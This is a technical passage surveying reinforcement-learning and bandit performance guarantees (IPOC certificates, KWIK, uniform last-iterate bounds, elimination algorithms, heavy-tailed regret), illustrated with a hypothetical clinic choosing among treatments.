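A clinic would want certificates that depend on the patient, because a learner's estimates may be precise for the typical patient but very uncertain for one with a rare combination of illnesses. ORLC-SI extends ORLC to *side information*, a list of numbers describing the patient that the learner receives before the episode. It assumes that the reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair are weighted sums of these numbers, and estimates the weights by regression. The certificate is wide when data from past patients provide little information about the weights that matter for the current one.

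Dann and colleagues tested ORLC-SI for 4 million episodes on a simulated task with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, where the rewards depended on ten context numbers. For the first 2 million episodes, four of the ten numbers were rarely large. Then the distribution shifted and they became as prominent as the others. The optimality gap and the certificates both jumped after the shift. Over the whole run, the correlation between the certificates and the true gaps, which the learner does not observe, was 0.94.

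The correlation shows that certificates and gaps rise and fall together, but not that they are close in size. If every certificate were ten times the gap, the correlation would still be 1. A second simulation, which ran a one-step task with 40 actions for 8 million episodes, provides a better measure for deciding when to intervene. Its correlation was 0.88. Of the episodes with a certificate above 0.2, slightly more than 42 percent had a gap above 0.2. If a supervisor intervened whenever the certificate exceeded 0.2, more than half of the interventions would therefore be unnecessary, but the supervisor would miss no gap above 0.2 as long as the certificates were valid.

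The certificates in the first simulation were far better than the theory guarantees. ORLC-SI's bound on the sum of certificates grows as √(S³AH⁴T), multiplied by the number of context values. For this task, that is about 55,000√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Averaged over episodes, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 5 only after about 120 million episodes. But the simulated tasks satisfied the linear assumption exactly, and the shift changed only which contexts arrived, not how the actions worked. If bacteria became resistant to a drug, the weights would change. The certificates would then be based on outdated records and could stay narrow while patients got worse.

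ORLC-SI has only a cumulative IPOC bound, and Dann and colleagues prove that it has no mistake IPOC bound. They construct a task in which two contexts alternate. The contexts can represent two types of patient, A and B, for whom the learner chooses between two treatments. The first treatment is better for type A and the second for type B. After the learner finds this out and stops giving the second treatment to type A, it still gives it to type B, which adds data to that treatment's regression. The regression's confidence bonus contains a logarithm that grows with all of this data, so the bonus for type A keeps growing even though no relevant data come in. Eventually the second treatment has the highest upper score for type A and the learner tries it again with a large certificate, a cycle that repeats forever.

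UCB and OFUL have the same growing logarithm. He and colleagues later introduced levels that remove it in a different linear model, but their result bounds gaps, not certificates.

### Learners that answer "I don't know"

An older criterion also requires a learner to indicate when it can't predict accurately. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a *KWIK* learner, which receives a series of inputs and, for each one, either predicts a number or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every number it predicts must be within ε of the truth, and the number of times it answers "I don't know" must not exceed a fixed limit.

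They illustrate the purpose with a traveler who chooses among routes whose costs depend on unknown weights. The traveler first takes a route that costs 13. Ordinary regression on that trip can fit the data perfectly and still predict a cost of 14 for another route, so the traveler never tries it, even though it costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that the first trip doesn't determine one part of the other route's cost, and would output "I don't know". An exploring algorithm can treat that output as a reason to try the route, as R-MAX does with unknown state-action pairs.

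Dann and colleagues describe IPOC as in a sense a generalization of KWIK. KWIK methods for reinforcement learning only indicate whether performance will meet a single threshold chosen in advance. An IPOC certificate is a number, so a doctor can apply a strict threshold for a frail patient and a looser one for a healthy patient in the same run.

A KWIK learner, which must say "I don't know" rather than risk a mistake, can need far more help than a learner that may guess. Suppose a drug works exactly when a patient meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from 20 possible conditions. A learner that guesses "it won't work" whenever it is unsure makes at most 21 mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, the number of times a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" grows as 2^(n/2) for n conditions, or about 1,000 times here.

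Each time a KWIK learner answers "I don't know", it receives an observation of the quantity it couldn't predict, which is an advantage the clinic's learner lacks.

### When doctors take over

Suppose doctors at the example clinic take over whenever the certificate exceeds 0.1, and always give standard care. Before the first patient, the learner has no data, so its certificate is 1. The doctors take over, the learner can't try its chosen treatment, and its certificate stays at 1 for the second patient and every later one. The learner's IPOC guarantee allows at most 10,000 certificates above 0.1, yet after a million patients, all million certificates have been above 0.1. The clinic has had 50,000 fewer recoveries than it would have had with the best treatment, the same shortfall as without the learner.

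This deadlock follows from the definition, but Dann and colleagues don't report it. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that the learner carries out every policy it announces. An intervention that replaces the policy breaks that assumption.

Letting the learner use the doctors' records wouldn't end the deadlock. With records of 100,000 patients on standard care, it could estimate that treatment's success rate to within about 0.01. But ORLC picks the treatment with the highest upper score, and the two untried treatments still have upper scores of 1. It would keep proposing one of them, with a certificate of 1, and the doctors would keep refusing.

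Some interventions leave the policy in place. Dann and colleagues give the example of an automated customer service that charges less when the certificate is large. The discount compensates the customer for possibly poor service, and the learner still gets its data. The closest medical equivalent might be to go ahead with the treatment but monitor the patient more carefully, with an effective drug ready if the treatment fails. That is possible for a minor infection but not when failure causes permanent harm.

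The doctors could also hold off on following the learner until it has issued all its large certificates. If the observed success rates stay at the true ones, the refined ORLC issues about 4,700 certificates above 0.1 in the example clinic. About 2,350 are for patients on the best treatment, another 2,350 for patients on standard care, and only 21 for patients on the worst treatment. Suppose the doctors could give standard care in all these cases while the learner still received the data from its own choices. They would gain about nine recoveries among the 21 patients and lose about 118 among those who would have had the best treatment, with no change for those already on standard care. With a threshold of 0.3, they would intervene only about 520 times and still reach all 21, and the gains and losses would roughly cancel. A large optimality certificate means that the learner hasn't ruled out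 a better option, but it isn't evidence that the doctor would do better.

Other research also studies learners that receive help, but with different aims. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids the deadlock because it tries to match its mentor, so each of the mentor's answers contains exactly the information it needs. For the same reason, it would never discover the best treatment if the doctors always gave standard care.

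Kosoy's result that a learner can surpass its mentor requires a mentor who sometimes takes the best action. In the clinic, doctors could give the best treatment to a random 1 percent of the patients they take over. They would have to take over about 235,000 patients before the certificate for that treatment fell to 0.1. The learner would also have to ignore treatments that the doctors never use. Otherwise ORLC would keep proposing the worst treatment, because its upper score stays at 1 as long as nobody tries it.

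The remaining option is to let the learner explore for itself some of the time. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, adds autonomous exploration to a framework in which the learner relies on a teacher's demonstrations and doesn't necessarily explore. It uses a type of learner that combines KWIK with a limited number of mistakes. In a clinic, some patients would then get treatments that no doctor had chosen and whose quality the learner couldn't yet guarantee. Steier recommends collecting more data until a policy's certificate is small enough, and only then deploying the policy, but in medicine those data also have to come from patients.

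## Uniform last-iterate guarantees and a shrinking limit on every episode

With a certificate, the clinic knows that patient 4,000,000 is about to get a treatment of doubtful quality, but the learner can still choose that treatment. The *uniform last-iterate* (ULI) guarantee, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, prevents that choice. In optimization, the "last iterate" is the newest policy in a sequence, not an average of all the policies so far. "Uniform" means that the guarantee covers every episode of a run at once.

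### One limit for every episode

An algorithm has a ULI guarantee for a failure probability δ if there is a function F such that

P( Δ_k ≤ F(k) for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

F may depend on δ only through powers of ln(1/δ), and on k only through powers of ln k and 1/k. The definition allows an F that never shrinks, so a guarantee's value depends on how fast its F falls as k grows.

Suppose the example clinic has F(k) = 10/√k. The limit falls to 0.50 at patient 400, so no later patient can get the worst treatment. It falls to 0.05 at patient 40,000, and every later patient gets the best treatment. The uniform-PAC budget of 100/ε² also allowed 400 patients on the worst treatment and 40,000 on anything less than the best, but they could arrive at any time, whereas under ULI they must be among the first 400 and the first 40,000 patients, respectively.

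The two sets of numbers match because of how ULI implies uniform-PAC. The gap in episode k can exceed ε only if F(k) does. With F(k) = 10/√k, that requires k to be below 100/ε², so at most 100/ε² episodes can have such a gap. This holds for every ε at once because F covers every episode at once. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if F shrinks as k^(−κ), for some κ between 0 and 1, the number of ε-errors is at most of order ε^(−1/κ), ignoring logarithms. Summing F over the episodes also bounds the regret. For the clinic, 10/√1 + 10/√2 + … + 10/√T is about 20√T, the same bound as from the uniform-PAC budget. Uniform-PAC doesn't imply ULI, because a uniform-PAC budget doesn't depend on the order of the mistakes.

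The sum also shows why F can't shrink much faster than 1/√k. If some algorithm had F(k) = C/k^0.6 for every possible set of success rates, its regret would grow no faster than T^0.4. But every bandit algorithm has regret of order √T on some problem, so no such algorithm exists. Liu and colleagues therefore call a ULI guarantee near-optimal if F is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why elimination qualifies

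An elimination algorithm meets the criterion almost automatically, because it never returns to an option it has dropped. Liu and colleagues reduce the proof to two conditions that must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ: the algorithm never drops the best option, and every other option still on its list at episode k has a gap of at most a constant times F(k).

*Successive elimination* always picks the remaining option with the fewest tries so far. After n tries of an option, its interval extends on either side of the observed average by

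√( ln(4An²/δ) / 2n ),

where A is the number of options. These intervals are wide enough to stay valid indefinitely. As long as all of them are valid, the algorithm never drops the best option. An option with gap Δ can survive only while the intervals are wide compared with Δ, and since the remaining options take turns, every one of them has had at least about k/A tries by episode k. Combining these facts, Liu and colleagues show that anything still on the list at episode k has a gap of at most

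√( 14A ln(4Ak²/δ) / k ).

*Phased elimination* works in batches. In phase ℓ, it tries each remaining option about 2 × 4^ℓ × ln(4Aℓ²/δ) times, then drops every option whose average from that phase alone is more than 2^(−ℓ) below the highest. Because the algorithm revises its list only a few times, it would suit a clinic where each result takes months to arrive.

The table shows when each method stops using the two inferior treatments in the example clinic, with δ = 0.05. The "typical" rows assume, as before, that the observed success rates equal the true ones. The "proved" rows give the patient number after which the theorem rules out further use of the treatment.

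| | Last patient on the worst treatment | Last patient on standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10/√k | 400 | 40,000 |
| Successive elimination, typical | about 360 | about 40,600 |
| Successive elimination, proved | about 3,700 | about 535,000 |
| Phased elimination, typical | about 790 | about 46,800 |
| Phased elimination, proved | about 10,900 | about 1,180,000 |

The limit of 10/√k is therefore realistic for a problem this small, although the proofs guarantee only a looser limit. Phased elimination has a better theoretical rate, with ln ln k in place of ln k, but its larger constants outweigh this advantage for any number of patients a clinic could treat.

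Liu and colleagues also show that the learner can explore within each phase using an algorithm designed for arbitrarily changing rewards, such as Exp3.P, and eliminate options between phases. This achieves the same rate as phased elimination. The ULI guarantee still requires fixed success rates, so it doesn't cover the changing rewards that Exp3.P can handle on its own.

### The late mistakes of optimistic algorithms

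UCB fails the criterion because the ln k in its bonus makes it retry inferior options forever. If F shrinks towards zero, it eventually falls below the smallest gap between the best option and an inferior one. From then on, UCB would have to stop choosing inferior options altogether to meet the criterion.

A more interesting case is lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm from 2014 whose name refers to the law of the iterated logarithm. In the version that Liu and colleagues study, its bonus after n tries is

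U(n) = √( (ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n ).

The bonus in lil'UCB doesn't grow while an option goes untried, so the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. It is near-optimal under uniform-PAC, but Liu and colleagues prove that it isn't near-optimal under ULI. Their proof uses two options whose fixed rewards differ by Δ.

With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inferior option can have the higher score only while its bonus exceeds the better option's by at least 0.1. After 665 tries its bonus is 0.10007, so lil'UCB doesn't try it again until the better option's bonus falls below 0.00007, which takes about 1.6 billion rounds. The 666th try is the last, because it brings the inferior option's bonus below 0.1. In that round, a limit of 10/√k would allow a gap of only 0.00025, but the actual gap is 0.1.

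The theorem guarantees that, for every small enough Δ, the gap at some late round k is at least of order k^(−1/4), far above the k^(−1/2) of elimination. The result is conservative. For Δ = 0.1, the proof shows only that the last mistake comes after round 145,000, when it actually comes about ten thousand times later. UBEV's mistake at patient 4,000,000 has the same cause as these late mistakes. Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB satisfies a ULI guarantee with a slower rate.

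An elimination algorithm with the same interval widths would drop the inferior option at about round 5,500. By then it would have tried that option about 2,740 times, four times as often as lil'UCB ever does. Elimination needs more data because it drops an option only once the two intervals no longer overlap, whereas an optimistic algorithm switches to the better option as soon as the inferior option's upper bound falls below the better one's upper bound. The ULI guarantee thus moves the mistakes to the start of the run, and in this example it also increases their number.

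### Many treatments described by a few features

With hundreds of treatments, trying each one in turn takes too long. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features, phased elimination can estimate the weights by trying only a small, well-chosen set of treatments in each phase. The limit then shrinks as √(d/k) instead of √(A/k), up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 treatments and ten features, the clinic would need about a hundredth as many patients to reach the same limit.

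This version still has to go through the whole list of treatments, which is impossible if the list is infinite, as when a dose can take any value. Liu and colleagues solve this with a *barycentric spanner*, a set of d options chosen so that every remaining option is a weighted combination of them, with no weight larger in size than a fixed constant. Suppose a treatment is a mixture of two drugs, and its benefit is a weighted sum of the two doses. Once the clinic has measured two sufficiently different mixtures, it can calculate the benefit of every other one. To keep the ULI guarantee, it must choose those two from the mixtures it hasn't yet eliminated. As the list shrinks, the remaining mixtures may all lie on a single line, and the older method for finding a spanner fails unless the learner knows which line. The new method finds the line during the run.

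The resulting limit is of order √(d³/k), and the regret bound it implies is larger than the best possible by a factor of √d. The constants are so large that, with ten features and δ = 0.05, the proved limit drops below 1, the largest possible gap, only after more than 500 million rounds. The method also relies on a subroutine that finds the best option under linear constraints, which is easy for some sets of options and hard for others.

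### Multi-step tasks and 10^60 policies

For tabular tasks with several steps, Liu and colleagues treat every deterministic policy as a candidate and eliminate policies in phases. Because trying each policy separately is infeasible, in each phase their algorithm first learns a model of the transitions between states, then uses it to estimate the return of every remaining policy.

During the learning part, the algorithm replaces the real rewards with an uncertainty bonus for each state-action pair, which shrinks as the number of visits grows. It follows the remaining policy with the highest estimated total bonus, which directs exploration toward the most uncertain parts of the task that the remaining policies can reach. States that only eliminated policies reach no longer matter, because no remaining policy's return depends on them. At the end of the phase, the algorithm drops the policies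 whose estimated returns are clearly too low. The next phase halves the permitted error and takes roughly four times as many episodes.

The limit on the gap in episode k is of order

√( S³AH⁵ / k ) × ln(kSAH/δ).

For a task with ten states, four actions and ten steps, S³AH⁵ is 400 million. Without the logarithm, the limit stays above 10, the largest possible gap, until episode 4 million, so it rules nothing out before then. With the logarithm and δ = 0.05, it takes about 3.9 billion episodes to fall to 10. The algorithm also has to list all 4^100 policies, or about 10^60, so nobody could run it on this task. It is useful as a proof that a rate of 1/√k is achievable.

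For the same task, this limit implies a regret bound of 20,000√T, ignoring logarithms, compared with about 630√T for UBEV. ORLC's leading term is 63√T, but that comparison is unfair because ORLC, unlike UBEV and the ULI algorithm, assumes the same transition probabilities at every step. However, the ULI algorithm takes the rewards as known, which UBEV and ORLC don't.

Liu and colleagues tried running ordinary PAC algorithms repeatedly with tolerances ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, using algorithms whose data requirements hardly depend on the number of steps. The obstacle was that each run has to start with policies at least as good as those at the end of the previous one, but a PAC algorithm that starts afresh ignores what earlier runs ruled out when it explores. They conjecture that ULI may fundamentally conflict with such a weak dependence on the number of steps. They leave a computationally efficient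 algorithm for tabular tasks to future work and suggest eliminating individual actions instead of whole policies.

The multi-step guarantee has a further weakness, because a policy's return, and therefore the gap, is an average over the possible starting states. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition for which the clinic's policy is worse than the best one by 0.50, while everyone else gets the best care. The gap is then 0.0005, and a limit of 10/√k permits it until patient 400 million. By then, 400,000 patients with the rare condition could have had bad treatment.

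### Learners that never quite drop an option

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, distinguish the hard elimination described so far from *soft elimination*. A soft method keeps every option but makes the bad ones increasingly unlikely. Their example, a simplified version of an existing algorithm called FALCON, chooses options at random and updates the probabilities x_i only when the number of rounds has doubled. It picks the probabilities that minimize

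(estimated average loss) + γ × (sum of ln(1/x_i)).

The second term becomes infinite if any probability reaches zero, so every option keeps a positive probability. An inferior option's probability in the solution is roughly γ divided by its estimated gap. Since γ shrinks as 1/√k, the gap of the whole random policy also shrinks at that rate, with high probability.

Hard and soft elimination differ considerably for a single patient. Around patient 1,000,000, ignoring constants, this method would give about one patient in 90 standard care and one in 900 the worst treatment. The policy's gap is only about 0.001 because it averages over the random choice. A random policy can stay within the limit of 10/√k while giving patient k the worst treatment with probability 20/√k. About 39,600 of the first million patients would then get the worst treatment, compared with 400 if the limit applied to the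 treatment each patient actually gets. For bandits, Liu and colleagues apply the limit to the actual treatment, and a clinic that adopts the criterion should use that version.

Tsallis-INF, another randomized method, has the same problem, though its faster rate can hide it. It is popular because its regret is near the best possible both when success rates are fixed and when they change arbitrarily. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, prove that its expected gap in round k is at most of order 1/k, and that no faster power of k is possible for this algorithm when one option is strictly best.

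This is consistent with the 1/√k lower bound for ULI because the constant in the 1/k bound depends on the success rates, whereas F has to cover all of them, and because the expected gap is an average over many runs. The constant grows as 1/Δ⁸, where Δ is the smallest gap above zero. For the example clinic, the bound falls below 1 only after about 64 trillion patients, and that figure leaves out a further unspecified constant.

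An expected gap of order 1/k also allows bad treatments to continue forever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. The formula for the algorithm's probabilities gives patient k in the example clinic about a 16/k chance of getting the worst treatment. Around patient 1,000,000, that is one patient in 63,000. Each tenfold increase in the total number of patients adds about 37 who get the worst treatment, compared with about 18 under UCB. This rate would not satisfy a patient who wants assurance that the clinic has stopped using the worst treatment, even though it looks better than ULI's.

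### Games, where good options can be hard to check

Most of the recent work on last iterates concerns games between two learners with opposite interests. Researchers study whether the strategies the players actually use approach an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The *duality gap*, the sum of what the two players could gain from such a change, replaces the optimality gap. If one player has only one action, the game reduces to a bandit.

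When each player sees only its own payoffs, requiring a guarantee on every round slows convergence. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best attainable rate for players who learn without communicating is then T^(−1/4), while the average of their past strategies can approach equilibrium at the usual T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a duality gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one.

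Hait and colleagues prove that the faster rate is possible for every round, with high probability, if each player also sees the other's actions. They explain why elimination doesn't carry over to this setting. Trying an option in a bandit reveals how good it is, but a pair of actions in a game is good if neither player would do better with a different action, and the players can find that out only by trying those other pairs, which may be terrible. In their example, two pairs have a duality gap of more than 1, and a learner has to try one of them to find out whether a third pair is nearly perfect, so it could never find out if it had eliminated both early.

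This suggests a limit on how far ULI can extend beyond bandits. ULI is easy to achieve when choosing a good option also provides the evidence that it is good. For example, a clinic would lose that advantage if it could confirm that a mild drug was safe only by performing a risky biopsy.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, extends the T^(−1/4) rate to games with many states and no resets. With high probability, the duality gap at every round t is at most of order

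(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ( (1 − γ)^(9/4) × t^(1/4) ),

apart from logarithms, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions and γ is the discount factor. L bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever the players do. The best earlier guarantee of this kind shrank as t^(−1/(9+ν)), where ν can be any fixed number above zero, so its rate was always slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Zhang's algorithm revises the estimates of future rewards that guide its policies only after it has visited every state at least once since the last revision. The targets in a rarely visited state therefore can't change repeatedly between two visits. Each update requires solving one equation in one unknown.

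If the second player has only one action, the game becomes an ordinary single-learner task, and the duality gap becomes the optimality gap in the worst starting state. The theorem then seems to give a per-round guarantee for multi-step tasks with an algorithm that a computer can actually run, though Zhang doesn't draw this conclusion. The guarantee would also remove the loophole for rare patients, since it covers every starting state.

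This guarantee has a slower rate and requires a strong assumption. With four actions, L = 100 and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below the largest possible gap only after about 6 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The bound on travel times has to hold under every policy, so no action may have irreversible effects. A task in which a patient can die doesn't satisfy this assumption unless the next patient counts as a continuation of the same run.

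### What the early patients pay

A limit of 10/√k would allow all of the first 400 patients to get the worst treatment. Successive elimination divides about the first 360 patients equally among the three treatments, so about 120 of them get the worst one. Under the same simplifying assumptions, UCB would give the worst treatment to only about 21 of those 360.

Liu and colleagues concede that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first, and that elimination overtakes them only later. They recommend finding out when this happens before deploying a ULI algorithm. In the example clinic, successive elimination settles on the best treatment at around patient 40,600, by which time it has lost about 1,070 recoveries and UCB has lost about 230. UCB's loss keeps growing with ln T but doesn't reach 1,070 until about patient 40 billion.

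For any real clinic, then, elimination leads to fewer recoveries in total. In return, the clinic gets a date by which bad treatment ends. Whether that is worth losing 840 recoveries is an ethical question with no obvious answer. Early patients might accept a higher risk in an acknowledged trial, with consent and close supervision, if it settles which treatment later patients receive as routine care, but all the extra lost recoveries would be among those early patients.

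### When the best treatment stops working

All these guarantees assume that the success rates stay the same. Suppose that bacteria become resistant to the best treatment after patient 100,000, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Standard care, at 0.65, is now the best option. The elimination clinic dropped standard care long ago and has only the failing treatment left, so every later patient's chance of success is 0.35 lower than it could be. Under UCB, the failing treatment's average would decline, and within about 4,000 patients more than half of new arrivals would be getting standard care.

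The opposite change is harder to notice. If the worst treatment improves to 0.90, perhaps because a manufacturer corrects a fault, a learner can find out only by trying it again. UCB eventually does, but elimination and lil'UCB never try it again once they have made their last mistake.

Every ULI algorithm has this problem, because a learner must sometimes retry options that look bad to discover that one has become good, and ULI forbids that. A clinic could monitor the success rate of its current treatment and restart the learner when the rate drops. But the restart begins a new period of exploration, which might put another 120 patients on the worst treatment, and the old limit no longer applies to them. Monitoring only the current treatment would also miss an improvement in one that the clinic no longer uses.

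### A limit fixed in advance and a certificate

If the constants in F are known, as they are for successive elimination, F(k) is a valid upper bound on the gap in episode k. The clinic could publish the whole schedule of bounds before the first patient arrives, and an ethics committee could check when the worst treatment must end. The committee couldn't do this with certificates, because they depend on data that haven't been collected yet.

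F has to hold for every possible set of success rates, so it is usually much weaker than a limit computed from the clinic's own data. At patient 1,000, the proved F for successive elimination is 0.90. By then the clinic has typically dropped the worst treatment, and the intervals for the other two limit the gap to about 0.28 for a patient on the best treatment and 0.33 for one on standard care. Once only one treatment remains, at around patient 40,600, the data limit the gap to zero as long as the intervals are valid, while F is still 0.17. F also does not measure the return itself. The gap could be close to zero even if all three treatments were nearly useless, and only a return certificate would reveal that.

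The clinic can have both. Successive elimination already keeps an interval for each treatment, so it needs nothing more to issue certificates. Every remaining treatment's interval overlaps with the one that has the highest upper end, so the gap is at most the combined width of the two intervals. These widths shrink steadily as the remaining treatments take turns. By patient 4,000,000, no treatment with a wide interval remains, so the certificates can't jump from 0.004 to 0.70 as ORLC's can.

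## What the guarantees allow when they fail

Successive elimination gives the clinic a date by which bad treatment ends, provided that its intervals contain the true success rates. PAC, uniform-PAC, IPOC and ULI guarantees have a similar condition. Each holds with probability 1 − δ and does not limit what happens when it fails.

### One deployment in twenty

Dann and colleagues illustrate how much this allows with a learner that makes a single random choice at the start (Theorem 2(d) of their 2017 paper). With probability δ it always follows a bad policy, and otherwise it always follows the best one. Every gap is therefore zero with probability 1 − δ, so the learner satisfies any high-probability regret, uniform-PAC or ULI bound, however strict. If it also announces a success rate of exactly 0.70 and a gap of zero before every patient, it satisfies any IPOC bound.

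With δ = 0.05, one in twenty of the example clinics may therefore give every patient the worst treatment permanently. Over a million patients, such a clinic loses 500,000 recoveries. The average loss across all clinics is 25,000 recoveries, and it grows in proportion to the number of patients, T.

The certificates fail in the same runs as the other guarantees. Doctors in the failed clinic would soon notice that one patient in five recovers instead of the certified seven in ten. But suppose the learner had wrongly dropped the best treatment and settled on standard care, with a certified success rate of 0.65 and a certified gap of zero. Recoveries would match the certified rate, and the clinic would have no sign that a better treatment existed.

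Sensible algorithms fail far less often than δ allows. Successive elimination drops the best treatment only if that treatment's record falls behind another's by the combined width of two confidence intervals. In the example clinic, with δ = 0.05, the chance of this is below one in a billion by Hoeffding's inequality. But this bound holds only if patients are independent draws. If every clinic in a hospital group received the same faulty batch of the best drug in its first month, they might all drop it.

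The failure probability also applies to each deployment separately. If the guarantee fails independently in each of 100 clinics with probability 0.05, the chance that it fails in at least one is 99 percent. Setting δ = 0.0005 in each clinic keeps the chance for the whole group below 5 percent. In a typical run of successive elimination, this moves the last patient on standard care only from about number 40,600 to about number 48,600.

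### Why the chance of failure can't be zero

Lowering δ loosens a PAC bound only slightly, but Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that with δ = 0, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T on every two-armed bandit.

The proof compares two problems that are hard to tell apart. In both, an old drug works with probability 0.55. The new drug works with probability 0.50 in problem 1 and 0.60 in problem 2. Suppose an algorithm has a finite PAC bound at ε = 0.04.

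1. In problem 1, the new drug is worse by 0.05, so each use of it is an ε-error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore uses it at most N times, where N is the PAC bound.
2. The learner's choices depend only on its record so far, and the old drug behaves identically in both problems. Only the new drug's results can make a given record more likely in one problem than in the other. A success has probability 0.50 in problem 1 and 0.60 in problem 2, and a failure 0.50 and 0.40. Each result is thus at most 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 times as likely in problem 1.
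3. A record with at most N uses of the new drug is then at most 1.25^N times as likely in problem 1. So in problem 2, the learner uses the new drug at most N times with probability at least (1 − δ)/1.25^N. This may be tiny, but it is above zero.
4. In problem 2, the new drug is the better one. In those runs, all but N patients lose 0.05 each, so the expected regret is at least 0.05 × (T − N) × (1 − δ)/1.25^N. This grows in proportion to T.

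The general proof replaces 0.1, the difference between the new drug's two success rates, with any small α. The factor 1/1.25^N becomes (1 − 2α)^N, and the argument covers every ε below α/2. This is why an algorithm with sublinear expected regret must keep retrying forever, as UCB does.

When a learner stops trying the new drug, the theorem gives little idea of how likely the new drug is to be the better one, because step 3 assumes that every trial of it fails. A more typical record in problem 1 has equal numbers of successes and failures. With 100 results, such a record is only about 8 times as likely in problem 1 as in problem 2, so a learner that gives up on the new drug at that point takes a serious risk. With 1,000 results, an evenly split record is about 700 million times as likely in problem 1 as in problem 2.

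### Retry forever, or risk a permanent error

Uniform-PAC, the mistake version of IPOC, and ULI with a shrinking limit all imply finite PAC bounds, so Theorem 1 applies to each. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ULI can't provide an "anytime" sublinear bound on expected regret. A designer whose system will run indefinitely has to choose between UCB, which never stops retrying suboptimal actions, and elimination, which has a small chance of a permanent error.

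The conflict depends on the "anytime" requirement and disappears if the run has a planned end. Suppose the clinic will review all its treatments after a million patients. It can run successive elimination with δ set to one in a million. Failed runs then add at most half a recovery to the expected loss, since a clinic can't lose more than 500,000 recoveries. The last patient to receive standard care is typically about number 59,200. The theoretical dilemma is therefore fairly mild for a system with regular reviews.

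### Heavy tails in algorithms tuned for the average

Endless retrying doesn't protect a clinic from a long period of bad treatment either. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study algorithms whose expected regret grows at the lowest possible rate, a multiple of ln T that Lai and Robbins established in 1985. For typical continuous rewards, such as a change in blood pressure, they prove that the chance of regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed share of T. If we ignore slowly varying factors, about one run in 1,000 has regret above 1,000. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed* because very large losses, though rare, are much more likely than under a bell curve.

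Large regret usually results from low early rewards from the best option. The algorithm then tries that option so seldom that it takes a very long time to correct its estimate. Overrating an inferior option is much less dangerous, because the algorithm keeps using that option and its average soon falls. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the inferior options' averages are close to their true values.

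This can happen in the example clinic with KL-UCB, a version of UCB with intervals fitted to the type of reward. At patient t, KL-UCB scores each treatment by the highest success rate at which results as poor as those seen so far would have a probability of at least about 1/t. Suppose the best treatment fails its first ten patients, which happens in one run in 169,000. A treatment with success rate q fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − q)^10. The best treatment's score therefore stays below 0.65, the true success rate of standard care, until t reaches 1/0.35^10, or about 36,000, and nearly every patient before then gets standard care.

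Each additional failure at the start makes the run of failures 3.3 times less likely and the wait 2.9 times longer. The chance that more than x patients get standard care therefore falls roughly as x^(−1.15), the exponent Fan and Glynn's theorem gives for these success rates. A long spell on the worst treatment requires both other treatments to do badly for much longer, and its chance falls roughly as x^(−10), so the example clinic is fairly safe from the worst outcome. But the exponent for the second-best treatment approaches −1 as its success rate approaches that of the best.

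More exploration makes the regret tail lighter. Fan and Glynn show that if a UCB algorithm explores (1 + b) times as much, the chance of regret above x falls at least as fast as about x^(−(1+b)). Doubling exploration, for example, cuts the chance of exceeding a given level of regret from about one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

### A bonus that withstands early bad luck

Even when exploration is multiplied by a constant, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only as a power of x. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) proves that this is unavoidable for any algorithm whose expected regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of T, a class that includes Thompson sampling and the usual versions of UCB and successive elimination. If expected regret grows as ln T on each problem, the probability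 that regret reaches a fixed share of T can't fall faster than some power of 1/T.

Wrong assumptions about the noise make this worse. For a UCB algorithm tuned to normally distributed rewards, the exponent is −1 if the designers assume the correct standard deviation and −1/4 if the true one is twice as large. With a million patients, that error raises the chance of such a loss from about one in a million to about one in 30, ignoring constant factors. Fan and Glynn find a similar increase when successive rewards are correlated, as they might be during an outbreak.

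Simchi-Levi and colleagues give up logarithmic regret and keep only the worst-case rate of √T, up to logarithms. Their bonus for two options is

σ √(ηT ln T) / n,

where σ measures the noise (1/2 for success or failure), η is a tuning constant and n is the number of tries. The usual bonus shrinks as 1/√n, and this one starts much higher and shrinks as 1/n.

Adding a bonus of c/n to an average of s successes in n tries gives (s + c)/n, so the learner in effect credits each treatment with c imaginary recoveries. Ten early failures make little difference to a treatment with hundreds of imaginary recoveries. The best treatment can lose its place only if its successes fall more than c short of the expected number, which takes a long stretch of bad luck.

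With this bonus, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T falls exponentially in √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with worst-case regret near √T can achieve a higher power of T in the exponent.

### One bound for every failure probability

In their 2020 textbook on bandits, Lattimore and Szepesvári asked whether a single algorithm could keep its regret below order √(AT) × ln(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ, for every δ at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues came close, with a bound that had extra logarithms of T. In *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Oh (2026) prove that an algorithm can do it without the extra logarithms.

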